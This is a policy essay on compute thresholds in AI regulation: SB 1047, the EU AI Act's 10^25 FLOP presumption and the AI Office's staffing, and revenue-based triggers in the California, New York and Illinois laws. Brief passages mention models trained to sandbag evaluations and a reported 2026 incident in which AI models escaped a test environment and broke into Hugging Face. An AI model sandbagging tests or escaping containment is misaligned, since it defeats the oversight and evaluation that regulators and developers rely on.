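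Newsom's two complaints, that the threshold missed dangerous small models and covered harmless large ones, call for different remedies. A rule triggered by high-risk uses would exempt a large model that only summarizes meetings. It would do little about a small model that helps someone make a pathogen, since that person is unlikely to register the use. To find dangerous small models, the state would have to test them, and Newsom did not explain how it would choose which ones to test.

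Newsom also asked for adaptability and for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The bill's annual updates partly met the first request, but they would only have let the state adjust the compute figures, and Newsom was questioning whether compute was the right thing to count. He rejected waiting for a catastrophe or leaving the matter to Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he announced the same day that his administration had enlisted experts to help the state. The expert group he commissioned in 2024 later recommended training compute as a first filter, which is close to the position he had criticized.

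### The case for compute

The argument for compute begins with scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers train it with more compute. Models with lower errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they malfunction. Heim and Koessler accept that each connection is loose and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk." They still defend it because it has practical advantages that more accurate measures lack.

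One advantage of a compute threshold, noted by Bommasani and colleagues, is that developers can tell early whether a model will meet it. They have to budget for tens of thousands of chips anyway, so a law can use their estimates to require precautions during training, such as protection against theft. Outsiders may also be able to check the figure. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model design. This works less well for developers that own their data centers, but they are few and conspicuous. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares start-ups and universities.

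According to Heim and Koessler, capability also tends to rise with the cost of development, so a trigger based on capability evaluations could spare small developers too. But developers cannot run the evaluations before training, and the results are harder for outsiders to verify. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the result, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers can also choose favorable tests or train a model to do badly on tests. Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute," which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods, but advised regulators against it because researchers had not agreed how to measure it.

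They conclude that a crude measure that is easy to apply should trigger light, provisional duties. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification, testing and perhaps temporary security measures, and the test results should then determine what else the developer must do. The executive order fits this advice well. SB 1047 fits it less well because a developer had to meet many requirements before it could know whether its model was dangerous. According to the summary in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Pistillo and colleagues similarly regard thresholds as a practical device that needs support from capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

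### Better algorithms and smaller models

Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, argued against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

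Cohere, which develops AI models and so has a stake in the outcome, summarizes the evidence for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The paper lists ways to improve a model without much more training compute, including cleaner data and better use of tools, and gives examples of small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it concerns the number of parameters, and a small model can use a great deal of compute if its developer trains it on more data. The smaller models were also generally newer than the ones they beat, though the examples do show that reaching a given capability takes less compute over time.

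Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a rate invented for illustration. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, so the regulator would have to cut the threshold to a quarter of its original level to keep covering it. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and companies train larger models, so even an unchanged threshold covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and warned that governments might struggle to keep up. A regulator with limited staff would then want to raise the threshold, as EPA did.

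In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argued against both raising the compute threshold over time and leaving it fixed. If the government keeps raising it, the rules will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. A fixed threshold will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would stop using compute as a trigger for regulating models and rely on existing law and voluntary technical standards. He would accept reporting requirements at the frontier, however, so he objects less to the executive order's light duty than to using compute for anything stronger.

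Ball also argued that thresholds give developers a reason to use less compute. US banking law regulates larger banks more strictly, but banks generally want to grow anyway. AI companies, by contrast, already want to cut their spending on compute, and staying under a threshold adds to the savings. Cohere similarly warned that developers might game thresholds instead of addressing risks.

These predictions are based on incentives, and Ball does not name a developer that trained less to stay under a legal threshold. Outsiders would struggle to document such a case, because a developer that cut compute to avoid regulation would look much like one that cut it to save money. Companies also had little opportunity to avoid regulation this way under the two American measures. SB 1047 never took effect, and the executive order lasted less than 15 months, required only reports and set a threshold that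 few if any models reached. Even if no company cut compute to avoid these rules, we could infer little about how companies would respond to a licensing requirement.

Heim and Koessler consider compute difficult to game because, with a given method, a developer that trains with less compute gets a weaker and usually less risky model. Better methods allow the same capability with less compute, which they regard as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters less to a regulator than they suggest, since a dangerous model below the threshold goes unexamined whatever its developer's motive. But they are probably right about frontier developers, because a company racing to build the best model has good reason to use any efficiency gain to improve it further.

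### Is anything else better?

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published soon after the veto, replied to Newsom and other critics that even a poor proxy for risk is worth keeping if it beats the available alternatives. Measuring every model's risks directly would require costly evaluations of thousands of models that nobody expects to be dangerous. Large companies could afford these evaluations, but many start-ups could not. Other proposed filters, such as the number of users or a model's demonstrated impact, can be measured only after release.

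This is a good answer to the demand that regulators look at "actual risks" in every case. The same reasoning favored testing only the flagged models in the invented example of the 35-person office. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which that office never tested.

How serious this is depends on what the rule is for. Transformer defends thresholds as a way to notice when a dangerous capability first appears. The developers most likely to reach it first are those training the largest models, and a threshold just above the compute used for existing models would direct testing to them. If tests find nothing dangerous, the regulator can raise the threshold again. Cohere's examples of efficient small models mostly concern what happens later, when others reproduce the capability with less compute, a problem the Transformer essay doesn't address. A compute threshold can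 therefore work well for detecting new capabilities even if it works poorly for controlling existing ones, and SB 1047's critics and defenders often had different purposes in mind.

### Compute spent after training

The harder problem for compute thresholds is that models increasingly gain capability after the main training run. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of data, which has traditionally taken most of the compute. They then improve it with further training, and may also let it use more compute each time it answers, for example by reasoning through a problem at length. The compute used to run a finished model is called inference compute.

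In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but thought these were unlikely to let it catch up with a model pretrained on vastly more. They suggested that a regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements, though that margin would not cover a 20-fold gain.

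Caputo gave reasons to doubt this advice months later. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, while new reasoning models were still getting better results. If capability no longer depends mainly on pretraining, regulators can't find the riskiest developers just by looking for the biggest pretraining runs. More companies might also reach the frontier, by more varied routes, which could leave a regulator that had planned to watch a handful short of capacity. Caputo relied partly on press reports and acknowledged that others disagreed about pretraining.

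By September 2026 Ansari was making the point much more strongly, calling the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier." His example is a capability that might need 10^26 training operations in one system but only 10^24 in another that computes more while answering. The figures are illustrative, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a regulator using a fixed threshold.

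Ansari compared the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's voluntary code, and found that none imposed a duty tied to inference. The comparison leaves out US state laws. The executive order came closer to covering inference than this suggests, because data centers above its cluster threshold could run models as well as train them. But the owners of those data centers had to report only how much computing capacity they had, not what they used it for.

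Lawmakers can fix part of the problem by counting all training, including what follows pretraining, as Commerce proposed. Transformer suggests also counting inference compute, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. Some earlier versions of SB 1047 included such a performance clause, but the version that reached Newsom did not. A performance clause would cover efficient models, but it would give up the main advantage of counting operations, because a developer or regulator would have to test a model to know whether the clause applied.

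Inference compute is a difficult trigger for a different reason. A developer can estimate the total compute for a training run in advance, but inference has no natural total. The amount depends on the customer, who may want a quick translation or have the model work on a problem for days, and it becomes known only after release.

Checking inference would also take much more work. Ansari notes that the few customers who rent enough chips for a large training run are easy to identify, whereas inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many sent automatically by software. Monitoring those requests would intrude on users' privacy. He assessed 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that commercial providers already used the underlying technology for 15 of them. However, this held only when the company running the model cooperated and its users had limited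 skill. None was adequate against a government running the model itself. A regulator that replaced a training threshold with an inference threshold would have to monitor requests that only the providers can see, instead of perhaps 15 companies.

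## The EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption and the AI Office

Neither American measure lasted, but the European Union did put a compute threshold into force. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and lets a developer argue that a particular model above it should be exempt from the requirements it triggers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office.

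### From a compute estimate to a legal status

The Act divides "general-purpose AI models," its term for foundation models, into two tiers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it assigns models to each. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model normally falls in the lower tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission allows exceptions both above and below this compute threshold. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job.

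The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the most advanced capabilities. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the lower-tier duties unless their model is in the upper tier.

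Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities." The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. Officials are supposed to assess a model's capabilities with technical tools such as benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), but the 2025 guidelines left those tools to later legislation. As a shortcut, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high impact capabilities.

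This is a rebuttable presumption, so the model counts as highly capable unless its provider produces evidence that it isn't. The AI Office therefore needs only a compute figure to impose the upper-tier duties, whereas without the presumption it would have to test the model first.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main pretraining run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting during training and after release, because the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated.

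The provider can attach arguments to its notification that the model lacks high impact capabilities, supported by actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to fulfill the duties. The duties apply during the Commission's review. Before rejecting the arguments, officials must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If they accept the arguments, the model leaves the upper tier, but the provider must notify them again if the facts change substantially.

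Each contested case will therefore take up skilled staff time, and there could eventually be many. Because the capability standard rises with the best models while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed, more and more providers above the threshold will be able to argue, correctly, that their models are nowhere near the most advanced. Diver's warning about petitions for exemption applies here.

Below the threshold, the burden falls on the Commission, which can designate a model as carrying systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the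 EU. The Commission adds that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Newsom complained that compute thresholds miss dangerous small models. Designation gives the EU a legal way to cover them, but it solves only part of the practical problem, because the AI Office first has to notice such a model and then study it closely enough to defend its decision.

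The Commission can amend the threshold or add other indicators through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

Compute alone does not bring a model under the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, calls this a structural loophole. Its main example is an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The guidelines narrow the gap somewhat by treating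 a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it provides to others. But a company that keeps a model purely for its own research may have no obligations to the AI Office, however much compute it used.

### Estimating compute in two ways

Providers may choose between two main methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and the average share of that speed they achieved (U):

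C = N × L × H × U

The architecture method starts from the model itself. For large language models of the usual dense design, the Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split training text. The six arises because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of them at a time, so entering their full parameter count would overstate the compute.

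The formula also shows why the number of parameters would be a poor trigger on its own. One of the Commission's example models has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because its developer used 3.3 trillion tokens.

Meta published the inputs to both methods for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, so one method can be checked against the other. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 percent of that peak.

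| Method | Calculation | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, at 40% of peak speed | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, at 50% of peak speed | the same with 0.50 | 5.5 × 10^25 |

At 40 percent of peak speed, the hardware estimate is about 16 percent higher than the architecture estimate, probably in part because the total includes hours when chips sat idle or repeated work lost in a crash. The last row shows what an outsider without Meta's utilization figure might get by assuming 50 percent, as the Commission did for two of its own examples. That result is 45 percent above the architecture estimate. All three estimates put the model far over 10^25, so the choice of method would matter only for a model near the threshold.

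Estimation error could matter a good deal near the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgment. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used almost 1.2 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. This leaves some room for gaming, particularly because the company also picks the estimation method, although it must document its assumptions.

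Companies have more discretion over which compute to count. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, whether before or after pretraining. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But it can leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and generating publicly accessible data.

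The compute count can also leave out the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, in which developers train one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. The compute used to generate the parent's answers counts if those answers become private training data, but the much larger amount used to train the parent does not. A distilled model can therefore gain some of the abilities of a model far above the 10^25 threshold while staying below it. The Commission would then have to designate the distilled model for the systemic-risk rules to apply.

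### Companies that modify a model

A one-third rule keeps ordinary fine-tuning from adding to the AI Office's caseload. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is in the upper tier, the new one is too, and the company must notify the Commission. The company's lower-tier documentation duties cover only the modification.

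For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Hardly any company uses that much compute for fine-tuning, and the Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion. It chose a proportion instead of a fixed number like the one in SB 1047 because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute.

A company that modifies a model often can't find out how much compute went into the original. If it can't estimate the figure either, the one-third rule applies to the legal threshold instead, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. As a result, a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify Llama would not become a provider, but it would if it used the same amount on an equally large model whose developer hadn't disclosed its compute.

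### Staff and powers

Provider duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Days before the Commission's powers took effect, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

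Other figures differ slightly. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports an earlier plan to hire 53 people. It is unclear whether the 38 proposed posts belong to that plan.

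Besides general-purpose models, the AI Office's employees supervise AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office gets outside help from the 60-member Scientific Panel. It has also set up a channel for people who work with model providers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on the models. These channels could bring in information about undeclared compute that the office would struggle to discover itself.

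Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had three main powers over model providers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as a sequence. First, it can demand documents and information. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Finally, it can order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

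In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue does not suffice. It had already been holding these dialogues for a year. A voluntary code of practice also helps it decide where to direct its limited attention. According to Christoph, companies that sign the code can expect more trust and fewer requests for information than those that don't. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not.

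According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Virkkunen confirmed them on August 29. The requests reportedly concerned systemic risk and went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu, although the Commission did not publish the full list. If 30 providers answered, each member of the regulation and compliance team would have roughly one company to review.

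Requests for information suit a compute trigger well. An outsider has to infer a developer's chip hours and token counts, but the AI Office can now demand them and fine a company that gives false answers. The Office can check the arithmetic without specialists in biology or hacking, but it needs them to judge whether a provider has assessed its risks properly. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that outside evaluators were still developing their methods and might get inconsistent results.

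### Why the counts disagree

The AI Office's workload depends on how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and published counts differ by almost a factor of two. The research group Epoch AI lists 33 models through mid-2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts about 18 as of May 2026, with three above 10^26 and around 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. The later count should be higher, particularly since CSIS took its figures from Epoch's own tracker.

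Missing estimates explain part of the gap. Epoch could not estimate the training compute of eight of its 33 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It included them because of their performance and their developers' computing resources. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that its online explorer plots only models with estimates. Anyone counting points on a chart of training compute would therefore find only 25 of the 33 models.

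Estimates also change. Epoch's list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but CSIS counts it among the three models above 10^26. The remaining difference of about seven models may be because CSIS left out less certain or less notable ones, but CSIS does not describe how it filtered the data.

Both totals are uncertain. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. The count could therefore range from nine, if it includes only the high-precision estimates, to 55, if it includes all 33 plus the 22 that Epoch can't rule out.

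The uncertain estimates are often inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch plots scores against training compute for models whose compute is known, fits a curve, and uses it to estimate another model's compute from its scores. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, so a regulator that relied on it would have put the model in the wrong tier. Better training methods make the problem worse, because they raise a model's scores without raising its compute.

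Outside checking is therefore reliable only for models far above the threshold. xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, is clearly covered even without an exact figure. A provider near 10^25 can calculate its own total to within 30 percent, but an outsider may be wrong by a factor of two or more. Bommasani and colleagues were right to doubt that outsiders could verify training compute without some visibility into the hardware. An agency that can demand records is in a much stronger position, but it still needs a reason to request them from a company that has not notified it.

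The number of models above the threshold also differs from the number the AI Office must supervise. Some models on Epoch's list may never have reached the EU market. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, which probably includes most of those on the list. The work of supervision also depends on the number of companies, because one provider can apply the same policies and some of the same safeguards to all its models. The 33 models come from only 12 developers. If the AI Office did write to more than 30 providers, it either looked well beyond the companies known to have crossed the threshold or knows of many more that have.

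Article 52 of the EU AI Act offers a partial remedy by requiring the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would let customers, researchers and competitors point out missing models without estimating anyone's compute. An online claim that the Commission designated three models in May 2026 remains unconfirmed.

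### Growth above a fixed line

Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 suggest that the caseload will grow quickly.

| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

The ranges in the first row are 90 percent intervals. The ranges in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) come from one scenario in which investment stalls and another in which it booms. Both forecasts project how much compute developers will have, then divide it among large and small models as it was divided in the past. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* assumes that the compute available for AI grows about fourfold each year. It starts from about 30 models above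 10^25 in April 2025, so its median implies that the number will grow more than fivefold in under four years.

Epoch's median forecast had ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but CSIS found three in May of that year. Growth may have been slower than expected, or developers may have stopped publishing the information outsiders need to estimate training compute. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. The three models are Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, and none are from Anthropic or Google. Yet the same CSIS report describes Anthropic's Mythos, which had a restricted release in April 2026, as reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

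A moving threshold would keep the caseload steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also examined a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Its median forecast is that this rule would newly cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. On Epoch's list, where Grok-3 has the largest training run, the rule would set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 and cover six of the 25 models with numerical estimates. It would also match the Act's definition of high impact capabilities better than a fixed number, because both would move with the most advanced models.

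Under such a rule, a developer could not be sure before training where the threshold would be at release, since a competitor might finish a larger run in the meantime and raise it. A higher threshold could only help the developer, because it would cover fewer models. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies tend to keep secret. And a model could drop out of coverage because newer rivals were more advanced, even though it was as dangerous as before.

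### The threshold the Commission has not moved

France and Germany began pushing for a higher threshold before the duties took effect, to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who helped lead the drafting of the code of practice, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025.

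France's interest in the threshold is understandable, because Epoch's rough estimates put two models from Mistral, a French company, above it, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. Tripling the threshold would exempt both. Raising it to 10^26 would match the American thresholds and exempt Llama 3.1 405B and all but three of the other models CSIS counted.

In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year in an internal note, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to legislation on the criteria for systemic risk, which may prolong the AI Office's dependence on compute. Until other indicators are adopted, only the compute threshold and the one-third rule oblige a provider to notify the Commission.

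Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. The CSIS analysis, which extends through June 2026, still gives it as 10^25. Unlike EPA, the Commission had the power to change its threshold, and two of the EU's largest governments were asking it to, but it was slow to act. Part of the reason may be the tension Bertuzzi describes between adapting to the technology and keeping the law predictable. A company that has just built a compliance program may not want the threshold changed, and one that planned its training run to stay under the threshold would not want it lowered.

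### Raising capacity to fit the rule

Instead of raising the threshold, the EU could expand the AI Office to supervise the models the rule covers. The think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is more than double the 72 people who worked in the regulation and AI safety teams in July 2026. On this view, a legislature that has decided which models are risky should pay for enough people to supervise them, and a staff shortage does not indicate whether a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP is safe.

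The argument is much stronger here than it was for greenhouse gases, where permitting agencies would have needed more than 200,000 extra employees. Pour Demain asks for fewer than 100 people beyond those two teams. A single large fine could pay for them many times over, although the EU sets the office's budget separately from fines.

Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the office with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but does not regulate them. The British institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and was free from much of the usual civil service bureaucracy. At least two AI Office staff had moved there that year. Transformer also reported a view that even 160 people might be too few, but that figure was for the whole office,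 not just the supervisors Pour Demain had in mind.

Hiring alone would probably not keep up with the number of models above a fixed threshold either. The two teams now have two to four people for each model above 10^25, depending on whether Epoch's count or CSIS's is used. Keeping that ratio for the 165 models forecast for the end of 2028 would take roughly 360 to 660 people. This overstates the need, because a company's second model takes less work to review than its first, but 160 supervisors by 2030 would still be far too few. More staff would help most with the shortage of expertise, which a higher threshold cannot fix. The Commission can deal more cheaply with the growing number of models that are above the threshold but well behind the frontier by raising the threshold.

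Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, suggests a third option. She told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that the office should concentrate them on the few providers with the most capable models. The AI Office can do this more safely than EPA could, because EPA faced citizen suits, whereas only the Commission can enforce the Act's duties on model providers. But a company that the office ignores must still evaluate its model, document the risks and keep the file current, even if the office has no time to read it.

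## California, New York and Illinois: compute combined with company revenue

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but apply most duties only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As chips get cheaper, more models will pass 10^26. Far fewer companies will reach $500 million in revenue, so the states' caseload should grow more slowly than the AI Office's.

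Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature had already passed a RAISE Act that, like SB 1047, combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's trigger. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

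Revenue is easier to check than the computing cost it replaced in New York. A developer near the $100 million threshold could have disputed the market price of cloud computing, whereas every company already calculates its revenue for its accounts and taxes.

### Counting compute and revenue

The three statutes define the trigger in nearly the same words. Under SB 53 (reproduced in full on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. This differs from Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining.

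The statutes leave open many questions about how to count compute, including whether a developer must include failed runs or the compute used to generate training data. The European Commission's guidelines address both. SB 53 gives no agency the power to settle these questions, because the only regulations it authorizes concern federal standards that can replace California's incident reporting. New York's enforcing office has a general power to write rules to carry out the law, so it could publish a counting method.

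A developer can come under these laws before it releases anything. The EU AI Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, but a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations and does not release it is still a frontier developer under California's law.

Most companies that adapt another developer's model are not covered. The California and New York definitions count only the compute a developer has used itself, so a company that fine-tunes an existing frontier model with 10^24 operations does not become a frontier developer. The Illinois wording is less explicit but probably has the same result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. Without these exclusions,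 the number of fine-tuned models could overwhelm a small regulatory office.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from all lines of business counts, not just AI. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same controlling owner. A frontier developer with no sales of its own is therefore large if it belongs to a large technology company. An investor with a big stake but no control is not an affiliate, though the statutes don't specify what percentage of ownership amounts to control.

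Using the previous year's revenue lets companies know early in the year whether they count as large developers, but the classification can be out of date. A developer whose revenue grew from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

### Which duties fall on which developers

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a short transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion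 in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes control. California and Illinois also protect certain employees who report dangers.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, how it secures unreleased models and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every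 three months.

Summaries of these laws sometimes confuse the two tiers. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers, although SB 53 imposes it on all frontier developers. The mistake is understandable, because in all three states the attorney general can fine only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that publishes nothing has broken the law, but the state cannot fine it under these provisions, so in practice the lower tier's reporting duties are close to voluntary. Employees in California can still sue a smaller developer for retaliation.

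The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires transparency and incident reports from January 2027, when it takes effect, but does not require frameworks or annual audits until January 2028. For that year, large developers in Illinois will have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though California and New York will. A sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to start the transparency and incident reports in January 2028 as well, a year later than the Act does.

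### The enforcing bodies

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks from January 2028 |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Body that sues for violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
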